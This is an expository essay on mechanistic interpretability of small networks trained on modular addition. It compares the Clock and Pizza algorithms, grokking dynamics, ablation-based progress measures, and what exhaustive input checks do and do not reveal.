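# Modular Addition Networks: What a Discovered Algorithm Adds to Checking Every Input

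## The task, the networks and what checking every input shows

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number p (the modulus) and keeping the remainder. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the everyday example of a meeting that starts at 10, lasts three hours and ends at 1, which is 10 + 3 = 1 with modulus 12. With modulus 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37.

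Since 2023 the task has been a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out a trained neural network's procedure from its weights and internal activity. Small networks learn modular addition perfectly, and there are so few inputs that anyone can check a network's answer to every one. Researchers have also examined the networks' internals and proposed algorithms they may use, chiefly two called Clock and Pizza. It isn't obvious what knowing the algorithm adds when the answers are already certain.

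### The networks

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network for p = 113 that much of the later work builds on. It is a one-layer transformer, a very small network of the same type as those behind language models. It receives three tokens: the number a, the number b and an equals sign.

The embedding first gives each of the 113 numbers its own list of 128 learned values, which start out random. Nothing in the input marks 5 as the neighbour of 6, so the network has to learn the arithmetic starting from 113 unrelated symbols. Attention then moves information between positions. At the equals sign, four "heads" each form a weighted mixture of the information at a and b. The result passes to the MLP layer, which has 512 simple units (neurons). Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it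 is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. A last set of weights turns the 512 outputs into 113 scores, or logits, one for each candidate answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest logit.

The attention step can use learned or constant attention. With learned attention, as in the network of Nanda and colleagues, the weights on a and b depend on their values. With constant attention, the weights are the same for every input pair. Zhong and colleagues trained networks of both kinds, and a range of blends between them, for p = 59.

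Constant attention makes the network simple enough to write on one line. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, give the logit for a candidate c as, very nearly,

logit(a, b, c) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ(c) · ReLU( ½uᵢ(a) + ½uᵢ(b) )

Here i runs over the 512 neurons, uᵢ(a) is what the number a contributes to neuron i, and wᵢ(c) is the weight from that neuron to the candidate c. The approximation drops a small direct path around the MLP layer. Everything in the formula except ReLU is adding and scaling, so the network combines a and b in the MLP layer if it does anything beyond adding their separate effects.

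Training usually produces circles in the embeddings of these networks, although nobody builds them in. For a whole number k, called the frequency, each number a sits on a circle at the angle 2πka/p. With p = 12 and k = 1, this is a clock face. With k = 5, each step covers 150 degrees instead of 30, so the numbers fall on the same twelve spots in a different order. The frequency therefore determines which numbers end up close together. For p = 113 and k = 14, the number 8 lands almost on top of 0, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one short of the 113 that make a full turn. With k = 35, it lands almost opposite 0. A trained network generally uses several circles, each in its own pair of directions within the 128-value embedding.

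Researchers find the circles with a Fourier transform, which measures how much of the variation from one number to the next follows a wave of each frequency. For p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, since k and p − k trace the same circle in opposite directions. Nanda and colleagues found substantial weight on only six, and the later layers of their network used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A plot of the embedding can fail to show these circles. In a 2026 set of training runs, 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, the usual two-dimensional plot of a perfectly accurate p = 113 network was a blob that looked like the plot of an untrained one. The embedding contained four circles of similar size, and each was visible only in its own plane.

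The same runs show grokking, a network's sudden success on unseen inputs long after it has memorised its training examples. 575-lab trained on 3,830 of the possible pairs for p = 113. Accuracy on these pairs passed 99% by epoch 136 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples), but accuracy on the remaining pairs did not pass 90% until epoch 10,017. Nanda and colleagues found that this delay disappears with enough training data, and that their networks never grokked without weight decay (a steady pressure towards smaller weights) or a similar restraint.

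### The size of a full check

A full check runs the trained network on every possible input and records the result. Counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 separately, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs for p = 113 and 3,481 for p = 59. For each pair, the network gives every one of the p candidate answers a score, called a logit. Keeping all the scores therefore gives 1,442,897 logits for p = 113 and 205,379 for p = 59.

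Checking every input takes a computer little work. 575-lab's p = 113 run went through its 3,830 training pairs 40,000 times, about 153 million evaluations, so a full check takes less than 0.01% of the computation used in training. It hardly needs a separate step. Nanda and colleagues tested their network on every pair they had not trained it on, so the training and test scores together cover the whole domain.

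Checking every input takes more work as the modulus p grows, but the work grows much faster with the number of terms in the sum. Doubling p only quadruples the number of pairs. Adding N numbers modulo p gives p^N possible inputs, so each extra number multiplies the work by p.

| Numbers added | Modulus | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | 3,481 |
| 2 | 113 | 12,769 |
| 4 | 113 | 163,047,361 |
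| 2 | 974,269 | about 950 billion |
| 16 | 257 | about 3.6 × 10³⁸ |
| 64 | 974,269 | about 2 × 10³⁸³ |

The last two rows describe networks that exist. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to add up to 128 numbers, because modular sums of that size matter for attacks on a family of encryption schemes. For 16 numbers modulo 257, their training data covered a fraction of 2.76 × 10⁻³¹ of the possible inputs, and they tested the result on 100,000 random inputs. In *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) tested on a million random inputs. Their best-known result is for 64 numbers modulo 974,269, where 97.0% of answers differed from the right one by no more than 5% of the modulus. A million random inputs are enough to estimate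 the error rate well. But even if a network got all of them right, its true error rate could be around three in a million, which would mean more than 10³⁷⁷ mistakes among the 10³⁸³ possible inputs, with no way to tell from the sample where they are.

Checking every input becomes impractical even on small tasks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked on a related toy task, picking the largest of several numbers between 0 and 63. They stopped at four numbers, about 16.8 million inputs, because a full check was not feasible for longer sequences. A fifth number would have multiplied the number of inputs by 64.

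### What there is to record

"Running the network on every input" can mean several things, depending on what one writes down.

The smallest record one can keep from checking every input is a table of the network's predicted sum for each pair. For p = 113, the table has 12,769 entries. Comparing them with the true sums gives the network's accuracy, which is enough to confirm its behaviour.

One can also record the numbers behind each answer. Every pair produces 113 logits and 512 neuron outputs, so the neurons alone yield about 6.5 million values over the domain. Much of the evidence for the proposed algorithms comes from such records. Nanda and colleagues plotted one neuron's output over all pairs and saw it rise and fall at frequency 42. They also fitted all the logits with five waves, one for each key frequency, and reproduced 95% of the variation. Zhong and colleagues compared two networks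 that both added perfectly and so had identical tables of answers. Across all pairs, the logit of the correct answer depended clearly on the difference a − b in the constant-attention network but not in the learned-attention network.

A network can also get almost every answer wrong while its weights contain some of the structure needed for addition. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied simpler networks without attention, including some that had trained on heavily mislabelled sums and got only 0.40% of answers right. It reports that the wave positions in their weights still largely followed the pattern for addition, and that idealised networks built from those positions scored 95.8%. That score should be read with some care, because the researchers supplied the clean waves in the idealised networks. But the positions came from the failing networks, and no one would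 have guessed they were there from a table of those networks' answers.

Finally, researchers can change something inside the network, run all the inputs again and record the difference. The usual change is an ablation, the removal or replacement of a part. Performance fell below chance when Nanda and colleagues deleted the key frequencies from the logits of four further networks, and improved slightly when they deleted all the other frequencies instead. Random removals are a useful comparison because removing any part of a network might hurt its performance. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which compares learning rules at p = 31, ranks frequencies by their strength in the first-layer weights, a step that requires no inputs. It then keeps or removes the leading frequencies and compares the result with that for frequencies drawn at random, using 20 draws per network. It also fits waves to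 the full record of logits.

Explanation and enumeration overlap, because the people who explain these networks constantly enumerate inputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) make this explicit in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They require that an explanation match the network's internal states as well as its outputs, and that the network keep giving the same answers when pieces of the explanation replace its own parts. They test each requirement by counting how often it fails over a set of inputs, and they applied the tests to the p = 113 network of Nanda and colleagues. An explanation differs from a table of answers partly in which data it draws on and partly in how someone then uses the data.

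### What the check settles, and what it leaves open

A full check gives the exact accuracy of one particular set of weights on one particular domain, with no sampling error and no risk that the test inputs were unrepresentative. The network has no embedding for 113 or for 5.5, so the listed pairs are the only sums it can be given. A full check also lists every mistake. For example, an earlier 575-lab run for p = 113 ended at 99.84% accuracy on the pairs outside its training set, which is about 14 mistakes among 8,939 pairs.

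A lookup table that lists all 12,769 pairs with their correct sums gives the same answers as the perfect network. The table is also smaller, since the network of Nanda and colleagues has roughly 227,000 weights, around eighteen for every row in the table. No test of answers alone can distinguish the two. Comparing logits would not distinguish them either if a larger table stored all 1,442,897 of the network's logits.

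The lookup table and the network still differ, most clearly in how they produce an answer. The table finds a row and reads off the answer, while the network has no such rows and computes 113 logits from two embeddings through a series of sums and cut-offs. A perfect score does not establish whether one of the proposed algorithms describes that series correctly.

The list and the network also differ in origin. A list filled in from 3,830 training pairs would be blank everywhere else, whereas the network arrived at the other 8,939 sums without training on them. Knowing that circles *can* do modular addition doesn't explain why training produces them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes this objection to earlier work and tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks through training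 and describes grokking as three stages, in which weight decay removes the frequencies the final solution does not use. A full check at the end of training would not test either account. Full checks repeated throughout training would show when the answers improved, but not why.

The list and the network also respond differently to interventions. Changing one row of the list changes one answer, but removing one frequency from the network shifts the logits for pairs throughout the domain. The original list doesn't show what those shifts will be. To find out, one must either remove the frequency and run every pair again, or understand the network well enough to work out the result beforehand.

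Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points. All of them used circles, but with three or four key frequencies where the original had five, and not the same ones. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single description that would cover such variety, and *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the Fourier analysis from two inputs to any number k. A full check of one network doesn't carry over to another, even when both are trained with the same setup. The 575-lab run with about 14 mistakes had the same configuration, random seed and training pairs as the run that finished with none. 575-lab attributes the split to tiny differences in the order in which the graphics processor added numbers. Over 40,000 epochs, these led to a different network, with five frequencies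 instead of four.

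## First view: the algorithm tells how the network works and how it learned

On this view, knowing the algorithm explains how the network gets from two numbers to their sum, and how training produced that ability. To make this case, Nanda and colleagues proposed an algorithm for their p = 113 network, tested it against the network's weights and activity, and then used it to analyze the training run. They called the algorithm Fourier multiplication. Most people now know it as the Clock, a name Zhong and colleagues gave it because it adds numbers by adding angles, as one does when counting hours on a clock face.

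### The Clock, step by step

For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p, so that the number a sits at angle wa on its circle. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. The embedding turns a into the two coordinates of its point, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these four coordinates into the point at the sum of the two angles:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

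   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. The output weights compare that point with the point of every candidate answer c:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

4. The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds the results, which gives the logit of c.

The value in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. No step has to subtract p, because numbers that differ by p are a whole number of turns apart and land on the same point.

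Step 2 is the hardest because it multiplies two quantities that both change with the input, which a layer that only adds and scales cannot do. Step 3 also contains products, but cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every input, so the weights can store them.

Take p = 59, a = 20 and b = 45. The sum is 65, so the answer is 6. With frequency 17, the number 20 is at 274.6 degrees, with coordinates (0.080, −0.997), and 45 is at 347.8 degrees, with coordinates (0.977, −0.211). The formulas in step 2 give the point (−0.133, −0.991), at 262.4 degrees. The number 6 is at the same point, so it scores 1.

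Unfortunately 13 and 58 score 0.994. Both are seven away from 6, and 7 × 17 = 119 is one more than twice 59, so on this circle they are the nearest neighbours of 6. A second circle separates them, since with frequency 3 they score only −0.62. Each added frequency has its own near misses, but they are mostly different ones:

| Frequencies | Score of 6 | Best wrong answers | Their score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
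| 17 | 1 | 13 and 58 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 17 and 3 | 2 | 27 and 44 | 1.86 | 0.14 |
| 17, 3 and 44 | 3 | 26 and 45 | 1.94 | 1.06 |

One frequency is enough to get every sum right, though with a margin of only 0.006. A network could widen this margin by scaling up its weights, but weight decay penalizes large weights, which is presumably why trained networks use several frequencies.

### Evidence in the finished network

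Some of the evidence comes from the weights, without running the network on any inputs. Besides the waves in the embedding, Nanda and colleagues examined the combined weights that lead from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. If step 3 is right, these weights should contain the stored values cos(wc) and sin(wc) and little else. Five cosines and five sines, one pair for each key frequency, reproduced the full matrix of weights with an error below 0.55% of its size.

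The next test used all 12,769 input pairs. Each of those ten waves is computed from its own weighted combination of neurons. If the network uses the Clock algorithm, that combination should vary as cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). A single wave of that form explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in each of the ten combinations. The fit that reproduced 95% of the variation in the logits also used every pair.

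Individual neurons are less regular. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from waves of one frequency and products of two such waves explained more than 85% of the variance over the inputs. Two of the four attention heads seem to contribute some of the products. A head's learned attention weight on the input a is close to a wave in a and b, and the head multiplies this weight by the embedding, which also contains waves. The other two heads mostly strengthen the waves already there.

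Finally, the researchers replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss. For a single input, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers has a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' outputs with their one-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
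| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neurons' outputs | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the five key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons that the output weights read | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten combinations and keep everything else | 5.27 |

The last two rows are the most persuasive. The ten combinations are chosen from the weights, without looking at performance, yet keeping only them does no harm, and removing them leaves the network worse than guessing evenly among the answers. The improvements in the rows above are large as percentages (the loss falls by 77% in one case), but they are changes in the seventh decimal place of the network's confidence. They suggest that what the waves leave out is noise, but they don't show that the network got better at adding.

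Removing frequencies from the logits again took a full run over the inputs, since the Fourier transform needs a value for every pair.

The evidence for the Clock is incomplete. The fits describe the MLP layer's output but not how its ReLU neurons compute products, and later researchers have doubted that the Clock occurs as described. The formula also fits some networks much less well. In one network, which trained on 80% of the pairs and got more than 99.95% of test sums right, the waves explained only 63.9% of the variance in the logits.

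### Looking back over training

The view's best example concerns training. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest until around epoch 10,000. To find out what was happening in between, they turned two of their ablations into measures they could apply to every saved checkpoint.

*Restricted loss* is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. It is low if those waves are already enough to do the task, whatever else the network contains.

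*Excluded loss* is the network's loss on the training pairs after only the five key frequencies are removed from the logits. The measure rests on the expectation that memorised answers are spread thinly over all the frequencies, so removing five should do little damage. If the network instead relies on the Clock for its training answers, removing those five should ruin them.

The two measures divide the run into three phases:

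| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls along with the training loss | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | high and flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During the long middle phase, the network still answers the training pairs correctly, but its answers come to depend on the five key frequencies. Performance on unseen pairs hardly changes because the memorised part still interferes. Test accuracy jumps only when weight decay removes the memorised part, after the network has formed most of the mechanism behind its success. The same phases appeared in four other runs. Memorisation ended near epoch 1,400 in all of them, while the timing of the later phases varied.

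### What the measures add to repeated full checks

If someone had instead run a full check at every checkpoint and plotted the accuracy, the curve would have risen early to roughly 30%, the share of pairs in the training set, stayed there for thousands of epochs and then climbed to 100%. Epochs 2,000 and 9,000 would look the same. The test loss would barely distinguish them either, because it was flat over the same stretch. The two measures do distinguish these epochs, so they provide information that a table of answers does not.

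But restricted and excluded loss are both calculated from a full check. Each starts with a Fourier transform of the logits over all 12,769 input pairs, so anyone who had saved every logit at every checkpoint would already have had the data. The researchers knew which part of the 1.4 million logits at each checkpoint to look at because they knew the algorithm.

The researchers could trace the learning only after training had finished, because the five key frequencies differ from run to run and they identified them in the finished network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise this as a general problem in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers usually derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training, so nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning is retrospective. Nanda and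 colleagues mention a partial remedy, which is to compute excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and take the highest. Researchers could do this from the first epoch, but only if they already expected the network to use waves. Nanda and colleagues also say that they cannot predict when the jump will come.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, come close to detecting the hidden progress without relying on knowledge of the algorithm. They trained networks with one hidden layer for p = 31, using unusual updates whose step length stays the same however small the gradient is. They chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000 before drawing the 20 runs they report. In every run, training accuracy stayed perfect and training loss varied by less than 8% over that period, while accuracy on held-out pairs climbed from zero to above 90%.

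They also periodically took the neurons' outputs, fitted new output weights using only the training pairs, and tested the result on the held-out pairs. They never put these weights back into the network. The refitted weights reached 90% accuracy on the held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output weights did. So the neurons' outputs already contained what was needed to add unseen pairs before the network's last layer had learned to use it.

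This confirms the central claim about hidden progress, on a window chosen in advance and without using any key frequencies. A second measure in the same work averages each neuron's output over all pairs with the same sum and calculates how much of the variation remains. That share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. An idealised wave network whose neurons square their inputs reaches only 0.4, so the rise is larger than it looks. Calculating the share requires knowing that the task depends on a + b, but nothing about angles. It therefore seems possible to detect hidden progress without the Clock, though the Clock adds a description of what is forming.

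A list of answers can also show more than the accuracy curve drawn from it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* examined which held-out pairs a p = 23 network got right after memorising its training set. The network was right on pairs it had trained on in reverse order, such as 5 + 3 where it had seen 3 + 5, and wrong on pairs it had not seen in either order. This pattern can be found from the itemised results without a theory of circles.

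### Corrections to the three phases

The order of events is better supported than the details. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network doesn't use the key frequencies during memorisation, and its weights shrink while the circuit forms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports otherwise on both points. In its p = 23 network, which had no attention and trained on 75% of the pairs, the memorising solution was already made of waves, with many frequencies mixed in each neuron. Later, as weight decay pruned the weaker frequencies, the test loss fell sharply, but the weights as a whole were still growing. Weight decay controlled their overall size only from about step 10,000, when the last errors slowly disappeared.

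If that is right, memorisation and the final algorithm are less separate than the word "cleanup" implies. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes the p = 113 network as moving from rote memorisation to principled understanding, and that contrast would also be less sharp.

The dispute about the weights may be due to differences in set-up. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that, across a range of configurations, the weights' overall size shrank steadily between memorisation and the onset of generalisation, to a median of 0.42 times its earlier value. That agrees with the 2023 account, as does a simulation in *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) of a network that keeps its training loss at exactly zero and only reduces its weights. In the simulation, generalisation emerged after about 1,000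 steps, along with circles of equal size in separate planes.

However, shrinking the weights is not enough on its own. *Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that weight decay only evens out the embeddings, and that the choice of training pairs sets a ceiling on test accuracy. The ceiling is usually 100% when the pairs are chosen at random, which would explain why others had not noticed it. The researchers could lower it by choosing the pairs deliberately.

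They also consider Fourier measures needlessly complicated, and propose using the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers, such as 5 and 6. This distance can be computed without running the network on any inputs, and it follows the test loss closely. But because it moves with the test loss, it can't be used to predict changes in that loss, which was the purpose of the other two measures. It also doesn't show whether the embeddings form circles. On a circle of frequency 52 with p = 113, neighbouring numbers are 166 degrees apart, so a shrinking distance may reflect little more than shrinking weights.

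The strength of weight decay determines how much a network keeps of what it memorised. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* trained two-layer networks on data in which 10% of the sums had random wrong labels. Without weight decay, the network learned every training label, including the wrong ones, and got none of the test pairs right. With a little weight decay, it learned the rule and kept the wrong labels as exceptions. With five times as much, it learned the rule and dropped the exceptions. When that amount was doubled, it failed to learn at all. Because the wrong labels mark what the network had memorised, cleanup is visible in its answers.

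Training can also continue past the third phase. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) kept training long after grokking and found that test accuracy fell substantially in both a modular addition network and a second model. Repeated full checks would have caught this collapse, since accuracy alone exposes it, but an account that stops at cleanup would not have predicted it. The phases also may not apply to everything called grokking. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduced the delayed drop in test error on a noisy task without any memorising solution, and suggests that the label covers several mechanisms.

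Barez and colleagues credit the general idea of two competing solutions with predicting "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule falls back on memorising when it continues training on less data. Experiments then confirmed the prediction. However, the prediction depends on one solution needing smaller weights than the other, not on the trigonometry.

### What-if questions

This view rests on an idea about explanation associated with the philosopher James Woodward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E. To explain E is to give a true generalisation that connects the two and says how E would have differed if C had. Such a generalisation answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". Coulomb's law explains the electric field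 around a straight wire partly because the same law gives the field for a wire bent into a loop. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation because changing it would not change the field. A generalisation can explain even if it holds only over a limited range, as Hooke's law does for a spring that isn't stretched too far.

Philosophers have applied the idea to neural networks. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes interventions that alter the parts of a supposed mechanism one at a time, as an ablation does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability by its search for causal, falsifiable explanations.

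Woodward's test doesn't immediately rule out the table of answers. For these networks, the table lists the output for every input, so a reader can look up what the network would have answered if a had been 21 instead of 20, or if the inputs had changed in any other way. Unlike the algorithm, the table can't be used to answer questions about the network's parts, because it doesn't include them.

For example, the Clock formula lets a researcher predict by hand the effect of removing frequency 35 from the logits of the p = 113 network. If all five waves had equal strength, the correct answer's logit would exceed those of the candidates eight places away by 3.6 with the frequency and by 1.6 without it, because frequency 35 does most to separate numbers that are eight apart. The real figures will differ, since the network's waves are not equally strong and the formula does not account for about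 5% of the variation. But the formula still predicts which wrong answers' logits will move closest to the correct answer's, relative to where they started.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* changed the rule its network's neurons follow after training. Accuracy stayed perfect when each neuron returned the square or the absolute value of its input in place of ReLU. It fell to 4%, about the level of guessing for p = 23, when each neuron passed its input on unchanged. The paper's proposed explanation is that the answer depends only on the part of a neuron's response that is the same for x and −x. The researchers found this pattern before they explained it, so it is weaker support than a successful prediction would be. Still, the explanation addresses what happens when the network is changed, which a list of sums can't do.

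### Are the waves natural only to us?

A Fourier transform finds waves even in an untrained network's embedding, because any list of 113 numbers is a sum of waves. After training, a few waves are enough to describe the embedding, and removing them destroys the network's performance. This suggests that the waves are not only part of the researchers' mathematics. But a description that is short in our terms could still be one of several, and the network itself only computes sums and cut-offs.

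A blog post, *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical ‘naturalness’*, replies that the form of the input favours waves. The network receives the number 5, for example, as a list of 113 numbers, with a 1 in the place for 5 and zeros elsewhere. For inputs in this form, modular addition is a convolution, an operation that slides one list along another. The Fourier basis is essentially the only one that reduces every convolution to plain multiplication. The author admits that this is a view through a "subjective lens". The argument shows that waves suit the task, but not that training will find them.

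*Probability-Signature Dynamics* tries to supply the missing part by starting from the training data. When the first number is fixed at x, every second number j has the answer j + x, so the data for x amount to a shift by x places around the cycle. Some patterns are unchanged by a one-place shift except for a constant factor ω. They satisfy q(j+1) = ω·q(j), and since p shifts lead back to the start, ω^p = 1. The only such patterns are the waves of the Fourier transform. The early training updates are built from these shifts, so each frequency in a neuron grows or shrinks almost independently of the others. Weight decay suppresses most of them, and the one with the best random start eventually dominates.

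This derivation doesn't assume a preference for waves. The same method predicted which frequencies would appear in networks trained on a different operation, XOR, and experiments found them. The derivation does assume very small initial weights and, in its simplest form, a complete set of correctly labelled pairs, so it describes the start of training better than the end. It explains only the circles, which the Clock and Pizza algorithms both use, so it gives no reason to prefer one algorithm to the other.

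## Second view: one table of answers leaves several algorithms open

Two networks can agree on all 3,481 sums for p = 59 and still compute them differently. Zhong and colleagues argued this by comparing a network with learned attention to one with constant attention. Only the learned-attention network behaved roughly as it would if it used the Clock. Attention can help with the Clock's multiplication step only if its weights vary. The researchers therefore proposed that the constant-attention network uses another algorithm, the Pizza. If they are right, we learn something from finding a network's algorithm that we couldn't learn from its table of answers.

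### The Pizza, step by step

The Pizza shares its first and last steps with the Clock, and w again stands for 2πk/p.

1. The embedding places a and b on the circle.
2. The network averages the two points. By a standard identity, the midpoint has the coordinates

   x = ½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

   y = ½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2)

3. The MLP layer doubles the angle of the midpoint.
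4. The output weights compare the result with the point of every candidate c.

Step 3 is necessary because the midpoint lies at only half the wanted angle, that is, at w(a+b)/2, or in the opposite direction if the factor cos(w(a−b)/2) is negative. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The region closest to that line is a pair of opposite slices, which gives the algorithm its name. Doubling the angle merges the two slices, because they are half a turn apart and doubling makes that a full turn.

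ReLU neurons can do the doubling approximately. Write r for the midpoint's distance from the centre and t for its direction. Then

|x| − |y| = r(|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ r · cos 2t

The approximation works because |cos t| − |sin t| and cos 2t are both 1 at 0 degrees, 0 at 45 and −1 at 90, and differ by at most 0.17 in between. The same approximation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives (|x+y| − |x−y|)/√2 ≈ r · sin 2t. An absolute value takes only two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The procedure never multiplies a quantity from a by a quantity from b.

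The logit for c on one circle is then

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock's logit with an extra factor in front, the midpoint's distance from the centre.

For 20 + 45 again, on circle 17, the midpoint is (0.529, −0.604), which is 0.80 from the centre in the direction 311.2 degrees. Doubling that angle and subtracting 360 gives 262.4 degrees, the position of the right answer, 6. The version with absolute values gives 264.2 degrees, but neighbouring positions are 6.1 degrees apart, so 6 is still the closest candidate.

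### The weak spot

Circle 17 nearly fails when 45 is changed to 46. The number 46 sits at 91.5 degrees, almost opposite 20, so the midpoint is only 0.03 from the centre. The midpoint still lies in the right direction, but any small error will obscure that direction. The same is true of every pair whose difference is 26, since the factor depends only on a − b.

The other two circles of the constant-attention network have the frequencies 3 and 44. On them, 20 and 46 are not opposite each other:

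| Frequency | Factor for 20 + 45 | Factor for 20 + 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 44 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The other circles can therefore partly make up for a small margin on one. If all three have equal strength, the right answer to 20 + 46 beats its closest rivals by 0.07, compared with 0.00015 on circle 17 alone. The Clock would give every pair a margin of 1.06. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, so the factor never reaches zero. The exact Pizza formula would thus produce the same table of answers as the Clock, but its margins would vary widely between pairs.

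Zhong and colleagues found that their constant-attention network had a further remedy, which they call accompanying pizzas. Each of the three circles has a partner with twice its frequency. On the partner circle the midpoint has the direction w(a+b), so there is no angle to double, and its length depends on cos(w(a−b)). The network reads this midpoint with a minus sign:

−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

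When a and b are nearly opposite on the original circle, w(a−b) is close to half a turn, so its cosine is close to −1 and the partner contributes at almost full strength. For 20 + 46, the partner of circle 17 has a factor of 0.999. When a and b are close together, the partner's contribution has the wrong sign, which is why the three partners on their own are only 16.7% accurate.

The partners seem to matter more early in training. After 600 epochs of a run with constant attention, removing a partner circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. In the finished network, removing all the partners lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the partners form to compensate for the weak pairs, and that weight decay then makes the network rely on them less.

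### Evidence that the networks differ

The Clock and the Pizza have different gradients. A gradient lists how much a logit changes with a small change to each number in an embedding. The Pizza first averages the embeddings of a and b, so changing either one has the same effect and the two gradients are equal. In the Clock, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b's embedding, and vice versa. *Gradient symmetricity* is the average similarity of the two gradients, on a scale from −1 to 1, over a sample of inputs and candidate answers. Zhong and colleagues used 100 random samples and measured 99.37% for the constant-attention network and 33.36% for the learned-attention network.

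The first figure is stronger evidence against the Clock than for the Pizza, because a network with constant attention has nearly symmetric gradients by construction, whatever its MLP layer does. The second figure doesn't fully match the Clock. In the Clock formula, the two gradients point in directions that differ by the angle w(a−b), so their similarity should average zero over all pairs.

The logits provide a more specific test. For the correct answer, cos(w(a+b−c)) is always 1, so the correct logit is the same for every pair under the Clock, while under the Pizza it varies with a − b. *Distance irrelevance* is the average spread of the correct logits among pairs with the same a − b, divided by their spread over all pairs. A value of 0 means that a − b completely determines the correct logit. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the learned-attention network 0.85. Zhong and colleagues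 treat this measure as the decisive sign of a Pizza, and gradient symmetricity as a way of ruling out the Clock.

But an ideal Clock has no spread in its correct logits, so its score would be zero divided by zero. The 0.85 measures only the irregularities of a real network. Zhong and colleagues were surprised that some of these irregularities depend on a + b, and guess that the final comparison with the candidates is imperfect.

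Their best evidence comes from *circle isolation*, in which they kept only the two directions of the embedding that contain one circle, deleted the rest and ran all the inputs again. For each of the constant-attention network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance in all 205,379 logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

The Clock and Pizza formulas overlap so much that a 75% fit to the Clock isn't partial support for it. They differ only by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, and averaging over all input pairs shows that the Clock formula should explain 8/π², or 81%, of the variance in a perfect Pizza's logits. *Grokking Can Be Steered* gets the same 0.81 when it fits each formula to artificial logits made from the other, and concludes that variance explained cannot separate the two on its own. It therefore fits both formulas together. Adding the Pizza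 to the Clock raises the variance explained by 0.19 on artificial Pizza logits, but by at most 0.0012 on the paper's own trained networks. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported for p = 113 is also more than the Clock formula would explain if the network were a pure Pizza.

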